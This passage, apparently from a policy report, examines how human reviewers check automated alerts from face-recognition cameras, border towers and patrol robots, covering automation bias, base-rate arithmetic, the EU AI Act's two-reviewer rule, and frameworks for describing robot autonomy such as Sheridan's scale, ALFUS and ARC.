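The share of correct alerts therefore depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd, even with the same software. With 50 wanted people among the 10,000, there would be 45 true alerts and still about 10 false ones, so 82% would be correct. With only one wanted person, about 8% would be correct. A police force that tested the camera on a crowd full of volunteers from its watchlist would get a misleadingly high share of correct alerts.

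SUPCON says its robots recognize violations with more than 95% accuracy, but the same arithmetic makes that figure hard to interpret. If it means that 95% of the warnings are right, up to 8,500 of the 170,000 warnings went to people who had done nothing wrong. If it means that the robot judges 95% of all riders correctly, the share of wrong warnings could be much higher. For example, out of 1,000 riders, 20 of them without helmets, the robot would correctly warn 19 and wrongly warn 49.

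### What a reviewer adds

In the next case, an officer receives the station's alerts, and nobody may stop a passer-by until the officer confirms the match. The table shows four officers who might do this job.

| How the officer reviews | True alerts confirmed | False alerts confirmed | Share of confirmed alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| Rejects half at random | 2.25 | 5 | 31% |
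| Confirms 95% of true alerts and 40% of false ones | 4.3 | 4 | 52% |
| Confirms 95% of true alerts and 5% of false ones | 4.3 | 0.5 | 90% |

All four officers are in the loop, and all four systems are at level 5 on Sheridan's scale if the software proposes the stop. This is true whether the officer prevents nearly every mistaken stop or none.

The value of the review depends on how much more often an officer confirms true alerts than false ones. The third officer confirms 95% of true alerts and 40% of false ones, a ratio of about 2.4. This raises the number of true alerts for every 10 false ones from 4.5 before review to nearly 11 after it. The second officer confirms half of each kind, so the review leaves the proportion of true alerts unchanged and lets half of the wanted people through.

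An auditor should therefore be careful with rejection rates. An unbroken run of confirmations is suspicious, as with the pepper-spray approvals, but an officer who rejects half the alerts may not be checking them either. The auditor needs to know which alerts were false, and one way to do this is to plant some known false alerts. If an officer confirms 8 out of 20 planted alerts, the police can estimate that the officer also confirms about 40% of the robot's own false alerts, although 20 is a small sample.

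In Hangzhou, a record goes to the center only after three reminders, so alerts are filtered before a person sees them. This saves officers a lot of work, but it could also raise the proportion of mistakes among the records they review. Riders who are over the line can move back after a reminder and drop out of the process, while a rider wrongly flagged behind the line has nothing to correct and will get the second and third reminders if the software keeps making the same error.

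### London's face-recognition trials

The best-known field evidence on confirmation comes from Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). They observed six of the force's ten test deployments. Cameras compared faces in the crowd with a watchlist, officers in a control room reviewed each match, and officers on the street stopped the person if the match looked credible.

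The software produced 42 matches during those six deployments. Officers rejected 16 of them and tried to act on the other 26. They lost four people in the crowd and stopped 22. Identity checks showed that 14 of the 22 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

Review helped, but its effect can only be estimated because nobody established who the 16 rejected people were. If all 16 matches were false, and the four lost people are excluded, officers acted on 14 of 30 false matches (47%) and all eight true ones. Review would then have raised the share of correct matches from 21% to 36%. On these figures, the officers did slightly worse than the third officer in the table, and they had specialist equipment and two researchers watching them.

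Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to treat a match as a reason to stop someone unless something clearly ruled it out. The police force disputed that the system was inaccurate, putting errors at about one in every 1,000 faces scanned. That figure can be correct even if most of the stops are mistaken, as the station example shows.

These results no longer reflect the software's accuracy. The Metropolitan Police's annual report on live facial recognition for the year to September 2025 lists 10 false alerts from more than three million faces, and 962 arrests. That is roughly one false alert per 300,000 faces, compared with one per 1,000 in the station example. Even if the arrests were the only correct alerts, about 99% of alerts would have been correct.

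At that rate, the station would get about one false alert a month among some 135 true ones, which creates a different problem for confirmation. An officer who confirmed every alert would almost always be right, so the force would have little reason to look closely at the confirmations. An officer who hadn't seen a false alert for weeks would then have to catch the one that could get someone wrongly stopped.

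A low false-alert rate also doesn't measure how many wanted people the software missed. Operators can usually reduce false alerts by requiring a closer match, but the software then misses more wanted people.

### Why people confirm wrong alerts

Automation bias, or relying on a machine's output instead of checking, leads to two kinds of error. A person may act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss something because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission).

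Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable, and others had none. Those without the aid did better on the monitoring task. People with the aid missed events when it failed to prompt them, and followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted those recommendations.

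The second result is the worrying one for police work, because the participants had the evidence in plain view on the same display. It weakens the common reassurance that an officer who can also see the evidence will catch the machine's mistakes.

But an officer can confirm a doubtful alert without being biased. An officer who rejects a match and lets a dangerous man board a train may face an inquiry, while one who stops the wrong person usually has to apologize, so it may make sense to stop someone on a 31% chance. The officer is biased only if they would have judged the same pictures differently without the machine's answer. A police force can address stops made on low odds with a rule about how sure an officer must be, but the rule won't help when an officer is sure only because of the machine's answer.

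Screen design can reduce the bias somewhat. An officer could see the two faces and record a judgment before the software's score appears. This takes longer and removes some of the convenience that police paid for. It also works only for matching. A border agent who gets an alert about a moving shape can't make a judgment before seeing the software's output, because the agent would have nothing to look at without the alert.

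### Experiments on supervisors

Most research on levels of automation has tested how people perform when a machine they supervise fails. One of the most cited experiments is Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which divided a task into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task with different combinations of human and computer handling these steps, and the automation failed several times.

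Automating implementation improved performance most, as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been implementing the decisions themselves recovered less well. Automating the choice of option reduced workload and improved situation awareness, but barely improved performance. People and computers did significantly worse when they generated options together than when either worked alone.

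Border towers and the Hangzhou penalty system leave people to carry out the action, so on this evidence they avoid the arrangement that did the most harm after a failure. Agents who drive out to look for people every night keep the skill of finding them. But if Hangzhou's officers stop warning riders because robots give the reminders, they may be slower to take over an intersection when the robots break down. That risk is mild, because calling out to a cyclist is much simpler than the task in the experiment.

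Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after the automation failed got worse. These harms were most likely when automation went from analyzing information to selecting an action.

A tower stays on the safer side of that boundary if it only reports a person walking north, and crosses it if it directs an agent to intercept them. Face recognition is harder to classify. A match is analysis, because it reports only that a man resembles someone on the watchlist, but everyone on the watchlist is there because police want to stop them. If officers presume that they should act on a match, the alert effectively recommends a stop.

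Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that such results carry over to complex work. Only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students, and in one of those four, military personnel did tasks outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning compared these four studies with their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. More automation went with better routine performance in one of the five, worse performance in another and no clear difference in the other three. The nuclear operators' situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of the combined result from the 18 studies.

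Five studies are too few to show that levels have no effect on professionals, and an experiment may find no clear difference only because it was small. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the predictions may hold in simple work, but they object to applying the predictions to complicated workplaces without a warning. They also doubt that researchers will ever collect enough data to fill the gap.

This distinction is useful here because confirming alerts can be either kind of work. An officer who compares pairs of faces all day does a task that a student could learn in an afternoon, so the laboratory results probably apply. A border agent may be weighing three alerts against the terrain, the weather and the position of the nearest colleague while monitoring a radio. For that agent, a trial on the border would be more useful than another experiment with students.

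### The alert that never comes

A person can confirm only what the machine reports. If the software misses someone, there is no alert, no record and nothing to review.

Over 200 days at the station, 1,000 wanted people would pass the camera, and the software would miss 100 of them. The third officer in the table would then wrongly reject 45 of the remaining 900. The police could find those 45 later, because each rejection leaves a record with a picture and a time, but there would be no record of the 100 people the software missed.

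Missed detections also make the machine look better than it is. Suppose a tower misses half the people who cross at night but almost never raises a false alarm. Agents find someone nearly every time they respond to an alert, so they come to trust the tower. The misses don't reduce that trust because the agents never hear about them.

CBP reasonably answers that people miss things too. In documents reported in The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol* (2024), the agency listed missed crossings among its main shortcomings and blamed long shifts in front of computers. It wanted operators to have to check the system only occasionally, "for accountability and compliance". Like South Korea's border sentry, a tower doesn't tire, so it could easily miss fewer people than an agent watching a dozen screens.

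The choice between them should depend on which one misses more, which requires a count from another source. The border already has such a source, because CBP is burying fiber-optic cables that sense movement, Santana reports. Suppose agents confirm that 100 of a cable's detections in a month were people, and the tower overlooking the same stretch raised alerts for 80 of them. The tower's detection rate is then about 80%, so if it reported 400 people in total that month, roughly 500 probably crossed.

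This estimate assumes that the cable and the tower fail independently. If a storm blocks the tower's view while rain fills the cable's signal with noise, both miss the same people and the estimate makes the tower look better than it is. Agents could check for this by walking the route in bad weather. Josh Sewell of the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense told Santana that he wanted more "robust evaluation" of the border technologies, and these tests would be a cheap way to start.

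Periodic monitoring finds missed detections only if the operator watches some of the video in which the software reported nothing. An operator who opens the system once an hour and reviews the alerts will see only whether those alerts were correct. Watching video is the tedious job the towers were meant to remove, but a random sample of an hour a week would be bearable.

### A second reviewer

The European Union's AI Act will address weak confirmation in two ways once its rules for high-risk systems take effect. At least two competent people will have to separately verify and confirm a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features before anyone may act on it. Providers will also have to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of what the act calls automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output.

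Two reviewers can help a lot. Suppose both officers at the station confirm 95% of true alerts and 40% of false ones, each without knowing what the other decided.

| Reviewers | True alerts confirmed | False alerts confirmed | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| One | 4.3 | 4 | 52% |
| Two, independent | 4.1 | 1.6 | 72% |
| Two, but the second always agrees with the first | 4.3 | 4 | 52% |

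The second reviewer removes 60% of the false alerts that the first let through, but also misses a few more wanted people. In practice the reduction in false alerts would be smaller, because some false matches, such as a wanted man's twin brother, look convincing to every officer.

The last row shows why the act includes the word "separately". A second officer who sees the first officer's green tick can defer to that colleague as well as to the software. A force could nominally comply with two confirmations a second apart. To keep the checks separate, the reviewers would need their own screens, and the log would need to record each decision before either officer saw the other's.

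The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the two-person check as disproportionate. Police and border agencies are the main users of this kind of identification, so the exception could cover most cases in which a mistake leads to a stop or an arrest. One argument for the exception is that a wanted man walking through a station may be gone before a second officer has looked, and a small force may have only one officer on duty at night.

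That argument is stronger for a live camera than for a search of old footage, where another ten minutes rarely matters. A separate part of the act restricts police use of live identification in public places and forbids any decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone if it is based solely on the system's output. A person must therefore still exercise some judgment even when a country drops the second reviewer. If an officer confirms every match, the decision arguably still rests on the output alone, but a court would need that officer's review records to establish this.

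## Should the levels be kept, repaired or replaced?

Levels are useful as short names for who does a particular job, but much less useful for predicting how well a person and a robot will work together. Some engineers would keep the levels and describe them better, others would also score the task and the surroundings, and a few would drop the levels altogether.

### The case for keeping levels

David Kaber, who with Mica Endsley ran one of the best-known experiments on levels, has set out many of the criticisms himself but still defends the levels. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, his reasons are that levels are "handy" and that designers should be reluctant to throw them out before they have a replacement.

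In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) defends using levels mainly at the start of a project, when a team has an idea for a machine but no prototype. The team can use them to list workable ways of dividing the job and to estimate the consequences of each. He says it should later add methods that need more information, such as data on how people behave with a prototype.

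A police force writing a tender is at a similar early stage. Without needing a prototype, it could use Sheridan's scale to choose between a robot that asks permission before ordering someone to leave and one that gives the order and then reports it.

Kaber also wants each level to include a description of how people perform at it. His slides give the example of a driver who leaves small corrections to the car, gets less practice, and may then be worse at taking over in an emergency. The danger is greatest when drivers' skills fade faster than engineers can improve the automation. The description of a Level 3 patrol car might therefore include how much manual driving a deputy needs each month to stay ready.

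The psychologist Christopher Wickens takes a similar view in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), arguing that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of Kaber's concerns.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will help, because researchers have so little performance data. They also report that two industries tried levels and were disappointed. Several airlines wrote policies that defined rigid levels of cockpit automation. But pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, which can't all be ranked on a single scale. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

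The other case comes from oil drilling. A software architect asked participants at a 2014 Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop whether they found levels useful, and nobody said yes. One workshop is weak evidence, and the society's PetroWiki has published an eight-level scale. The airline case is more relevant to police robots, because Spot's obstacle detection, arm and route-following are also separate features.

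The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels offer an intuitive description, but suspect that levels stop being useful after the concept stage. Kaber wants designers to use them at roughly that stage.

Most of these objections also concern prediction, and lawmakers often need something simpler. RoboticLab says one reason for having levels is to apply different regulations to each. A city could ban robots from giving orders to the public at any level above 5 on Sheridan's scale, so an officer would have to approve every order. The rule would work even if nobody could predict how alert the officer would be. But lawmakers would have to name the scale and the function in the rule, which sellers seldom do.

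### Scoring the job as well as the robot

A washing machine needs nobody during a wash cycle, but few people would call it highly autonomous. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses this example to explain why independence from people is not enough. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007) came out of 17 workshops, the first of which brought together more than 20 government organizations. It scores three things:

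- Mission complexity is higher when a robot has tight time limits, must coordinate with others or faces an adversary.
- Environmental complexity is higher when the surroundings change, the light is poor or radio interference disrupts the robot's signals.
- Human independence is higher when the robot does more of the sensing, planning and deciding by itself.

For each of these, an evaluator scores the robot on several measures and takes a weighted average. Suppose a garage patrol robot scores 9 out of 10 for the time it works without an operator, 3 for planning its own patrols and 6 for understanding what it sees. With equal weights, its human independence score is 6. Counting planning twice lowers the score to 5.25, while counting unattended time twice raises it to 6.75. A seller and a skeptical buyer could therefore agree on every measurement and still report different scores.

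NIST allows evaluators to combine the three scores into one number but warns that the result is "probably an over-simplified index". Keeping the scores separate and comparing each with what the job demands is more useful. NIST suggests that risk rises with the gap between what a mission requires and what the robot can handle. If an airport's corridors rated 7 for environmental complexity and a robot had proved itself only in parking lots rated 4, the buyer would know about the gap before signing a contract. San Antonio's airport might have benefited from such a comparison.

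The scores are difficult to produce. NIST acknowledged that how to measure a robot's abilities was still an open issue. The three scores also overlap, because the amount of human involvement a mission requires can add to its complexity.

ALFUS also has no separate score for the harm a decision could do to a bystander. A scheme for weapons by Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz comes closer to providing one. Its three dimensions are the command relationship between person and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision the machine makes. Only the last dimension distinguishes Scharre's land mine from his toaster. It is also the only one that distinguishes a robot that fires pepper spray unless an officer objects from a robot that plays a warning unless an officer objects.

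Horowitz and Scharre's scheme has no numbers, so a city couldn't use it to set a threshold, but the city could use the three headings to organize its questions to a supplier.

### Limits that depend on contact

A newer proposal, *ARC* (Autonomous Robotics Compliance), connects autonomy directly to what a robot does to people. In this paper from the company Wybe Labs, Eide and Holt (2026) argue that showing a robot can do something doesn't establish that it should have permission to do it.

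ARC has three layers. The first is a test of whether the robot's AI model stays within physical safety limits. The second is an independent body's assessment of the complete robot. In the third, the site's operator and a named responsible person authorize one robot to do one kind of task at one site. The same robot could therefore be allowed to work alone in a warehouse but need supervision in a care home.

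The authorization includes an autonomy level and a contact class, which can cap the autonomy level. The autonomy levels are A0 (teleoperation), A1 (assisted execution), A2 (supervised work on a task), A3 (conditional autonomy), A4 (limited high autonomy) and A5 (open autonomy). ARC provides no way to qualify for A5, because Eide and Holt don't think the available evidence can support it.

| Contact class | What the robot does | Cap on autonomy |
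|---|---|---|
| C0 | Has no contact with people | None from contact |
| C1 | Works near people and interacts with them | None from contact |
| C2 | Gives physical assistance | A2, with live supervision |
| C3 | Takes part in clinical or bodily procedures | A1, with continuous supervision |

Further caps apply to robots that learn. A robot that keeps learning at its site can go no higher than A3, because its behavior may change after the assessment. A robot that learns from a whole fleet is usually limited to A2.

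A robot starts with provisional permission and must meet performance requirements to get more. In the example for A3 in a care home, it needs at least 400 supervised hours, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours and no unresolved incident involving an injury or near miss. It must also respond to at least 98% of exceptions with a set routine, which includes announcing its status, withdrawing to a safe position and notifying the responsible person. A minor injury or near miss automatically suspends the permission.

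A 400-hour trial is too short to enforce the intervention limit reliably. At 0.25 per 100 hours, the limit allows only one intervention in the whole trial. If interventions occur at random, a robot that needs them twice as often as the limit allows would average two per trial, but it would still pass about 41% of the time.

- Chance of no interventions: e⁻² = 14%
- Chance of exactly one: 2 × e⁻² = 27%
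- Chance of passing: 41%

A robot exactly at the limit would fail about 26% of the time. If the test ran for 4,000 hours and allowed 10 interventions, a robot that needed interventions at twice the allowed rate would pass only about 1% of the time, but the test would take 500 eight-hour nights. Eide and Holt acknowledge that their proposed thresholds lack empirical validation.

ARC would need more changes before a police force could use it. Its contact classes come from care work, where the main worry is a robot that touches someone. A robot that fires pepper spray from ten feet away touches nobody, so it could arguably count as C1 and not be subject to the autonomy caps. Police would need classes based on force, with the lowest caps for the most harmful weapons, much as Sinclair suggested. The proposal also has no class for a street or a public garage, because its settings are limited to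 controlled industrial sites, certified institutions and private households.

Wybe Labs also wrote the standards for two of the three layers, and neither has been officially adopted. The idea of a cap is useful without them. For example, a city could let a robot speak to people at one level of autonomy but require closer supervision before it blocks someone's way.

### Advice to drop the levels

The best-known official call to drop levels came from the US military. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), concluded that levels were not very helpful to designers and could do harm by drawing attention to the computer and away from its work with an operator. Levels also implied that a vehicle could stay at one level for a whole mission, when it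 may need a person for some functions while performing others alone.

The Defense Science Board thought that the Pentagon used too little autonomy, and listed automated takeoff and landing among the proven features that deserved wider use. It complained that the levels had led to machines with specific functions but little ability to cope when something unexpected happened.

The task force wanted designers to look at a system in three ways instead of using levels. A police force could look at a garage robot in the same three ways.

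The first concerns the chain of command. A robot that needs less steering may free the officer who watches it but create more work for the sergeant, who has to coordinate it with foot patrols. The second covers the phases of a mission. The robot might drive alone on a quiet round but need an officer's help when a fire alarm sends crowds onto the ramps. The last covers trade-offs. The shortest patrol route saves battery power, but the robot may keep following it after a car has blocked its view of a stairwell.

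The Pentagon's research planners adopted this advice, at least in writing. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) repeated the recommendation to use the three-part framework. But the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued a few months after the task force reported, still sorts them into categories. A rule about which weapons need senior approval has to separate those that do from those that don't, and the task force's framework doesn't provide a way to do that.

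The directive's categories also avoid the task force's main objection, because they are based mostly on one function, selecting targets, rather than on the whole weapon. Lawmakers can take the same approach to police robots even if engineers stop using levels.

### Mapping who depends on whom

Johnson and colleagues offer a more detailed alternative, which starts from two meanings of autonomy. A machine is self-sufficient if it can do a task without help, and self-directed if it is free from outside control. A garage robot might be able to detect a trespasser and play a warning without help, but be allowed to play it only when an officer approves. It would be highly self-sufficient but have little self-direction, and a middling level of autonomy would describe neither well.

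Their method maps how the person and the machine depend on each other. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Choose one activity, list its steps and write down who performs each.
2. For each of the person's steps, list what the person needs from the machine.
3. For each of the machine's steps, list what the machine needs from the person.
4. Separate hard needs, without which the step cannot happen, from soft needs, which only help.
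5. Change who does one step, then check which needs nobody now meets.

The table applies this to a warning in the garage.

| Step | Who does it | Hard need from the other | Soft need from the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report someone by the stairs | Robot | The hours when the garage is closed | A note that cleaners are working late |
| Judge whether they are trespassing | Officer | Live video | The software's reasons and how sure it is |
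| Approve a warning | Officer | A proposed warning | News that the person is already leaving |
| Play the warning | Robot | The officer's approval | Advice on which language to use |
| Report the result | Robot | None | The officer's preferences about what to report |

Suppose the supplier offers an update that lets the robot play the warning without approval and report it afterward. On Sheridan's scale, this moves the decision from level 5 to level 7. As the table shows, the robot also no longer has to send a proposed warning, so the officer may not see the software's reasons in time to question them. An officer who recognizes a cleaner on the video has no way to pass this on before the robot plays the warning.

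Johnson and colleagues found the same two problems in their own example. When a computer stops waiting for a person's request before it selects an action, the person has less power to direct it and no longer sees the options. In the garage, the police could solve part of the problem by letting officers enter the cleaners' shifts in advance, but they would be unlikely to think of that from reading "level 7".

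Soft needs are easy to overlook because the robot works without them. Johnson and colleagues think that meeting them separates great teams from good ones. For example, if a patrol robot reports that it is running late, the officer may avoid a needless search for it.

The method takes a lot of work because somebody who knows the job has to fill in a table for every important activity. Two analysts may also list different needs. According to Kaber's slides, the method requires data on what each party can do and on the planned workflow, which a buyer may not have before a trial. The result is hard to turn into a law because it has no threshold. Jamieson and Skraaning, who are willing to give up levels, still warn against building a model around any single idea, including teamwork.

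### Measuring what the robot does

All these methods can rely heavily on what designers say a robot will do. Behavioral measures use what it does, which may differ. The simplest is the rate at which people intervene, as in ARC. To calculate it, a police force needs the robot's operating hours, a log of every intervention and a consistent rule for what counts as one. An officer who stops the robot before it hits a pillar has clearly intervened, but one who sends it back to look at a parked car may only be making an ordinary change of plan.

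A low rate may also mean that nobody is correcting the robot's mistakes, for example because the supervising officer is looking at another screen. The police would need to review a sample of the video as well, and count the times when someone should have stepped in but didn't.

Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, describes an earlier measure by Meakin that compares interventions with the number of changes in the robot's surroundings. Roughly, it gives the share of changes that happen without a supervisor:

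Independence = (changes − interventions) ÷ changes

The independence percentage depends heavily on what counts as a change. Suppose a robot makes 10 laps of a garage with 100 parking bays, and an officer intervenes five times. Counting each bay it passes as a change gives 1,000 changes and 99.5% independence, while counting each lap gives 10 changes and 50% independence. Two suppliers' figures are therefore comparable only if both suppliers counted changes in the same way.

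Pittman wanted a measure for observers who don't know how a machine was designed, such as soldiers who encounter an unfamiliar one. An observer would record the machine's actions and compare them with a table of what a person would do. The score is the "edit distance", the number of changes needed to turn the machine's sequence of actions into the person's. Suppose a guard would drive forward, stop, look left and drive on. If the robot does the same without looking left, the distance is one. Pittman then converts the score into a driving level, so that a score from 3.0 to 3.9 means Level 3.

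This measure needs a separate table of human actions for each kind of machine and task, since a table for a turning car doesn't apply to a drone. A more basic problem is that acting differently from a person isn't the same as acting without one. A robot that does ordinary things in a muddled order would score high, while a very capable robot that drives just like a careful guard would score low. Pittman presents the measure as a theoretical framework. Police have little need for it with their own robots, because they can check the control logs to see when somebody was steering.

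### One robot, four descriptions

Suppose a city council is deciding whether to put a patrol robot in a public garage. The robot has a camera and a loudspeaker, drives a route people have set, and uses software to detect people. When it finds someone after closing time, it proposes a recorded warning, which it plays only if an officer approves. The supplier tests each software update before installing it. The scores and costs below are rough estimates.

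| Description | Result | What the council learns | What it takes to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 7 on Beer, Fisk and Rogers's robot scale | The robot does most of the work and asks for help | An hour with the manual |
| Function profile | Moving: robot drives a set route. Detecting: software. Deciding: officer approves each warning. Carrying out: robot plays it | Who does each job | A day or two for the manual, a demonstration and questions to the supplier |
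| ALFUS | Mission 3, environment 5, human independence 6, each out of 10 | How hard the job and the garage are, as well as how independent the robot is | Several weeks of expert testing, and agreement on measures and weights |
| ARC | A2, C1, tested updates only, provisional; no environment class fits | That someone must supervise, and what evidence would allow less supervision | Model tests, an independent assessment and at least 400 supervised hours to move up to A3 |

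The single level takes little effort to assign but is easy to misread, since a 7 on Sheridan's scale means something quite different. The profile takes only a little more effort and shows whether a machine can order residents to leave, which is what they are most likely to ask.

ALFUS is worth the weeks it takes mainly if the council plans to use the robot elsewhere. A busy street might score 8 for environmental complexity, so a good record in the garage would be weak evidence that the robot could cope on the street. If the council only wants to cover one garage, it could learn more from a trial of the same length.

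ARC is the most expensive. At $50 an hour, 400 hours of supervision would cost $20,000, close to the $21,000 annual fee for San Antonio's K5, and the tests and the assessment would cost extra. But much of that money would buy evidence about the robot's performance in this garage, which a level or a profile doesn't provide.

The descriptions also differ in how well they show changes. Suppose that after six months the supplier installs the update that lets the robot play warnings without approval. Its level on the robot scale could stay at 7, because it still patrols alone and calls for help when it has trouble. Its human independence under ALFUS might rise from 6 to 6.3, if the score for unattended time goes from 9 to 10. The profile would change from "officer approves each warning" to "software decides", which a council member would notice at once. Under ARC, the robot would probably need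 to qualify for A3 before the police could use the update.

A council could get much of the benefit of ARC without adopting it by putting the function profile in the contract, requiring a supervised trial with a log of interventions, and making the supplier ask permission before changing any entry in the profile. The trial would still need staged incidents, because a robot that never detects anyone would give an officer little reason to intervene.
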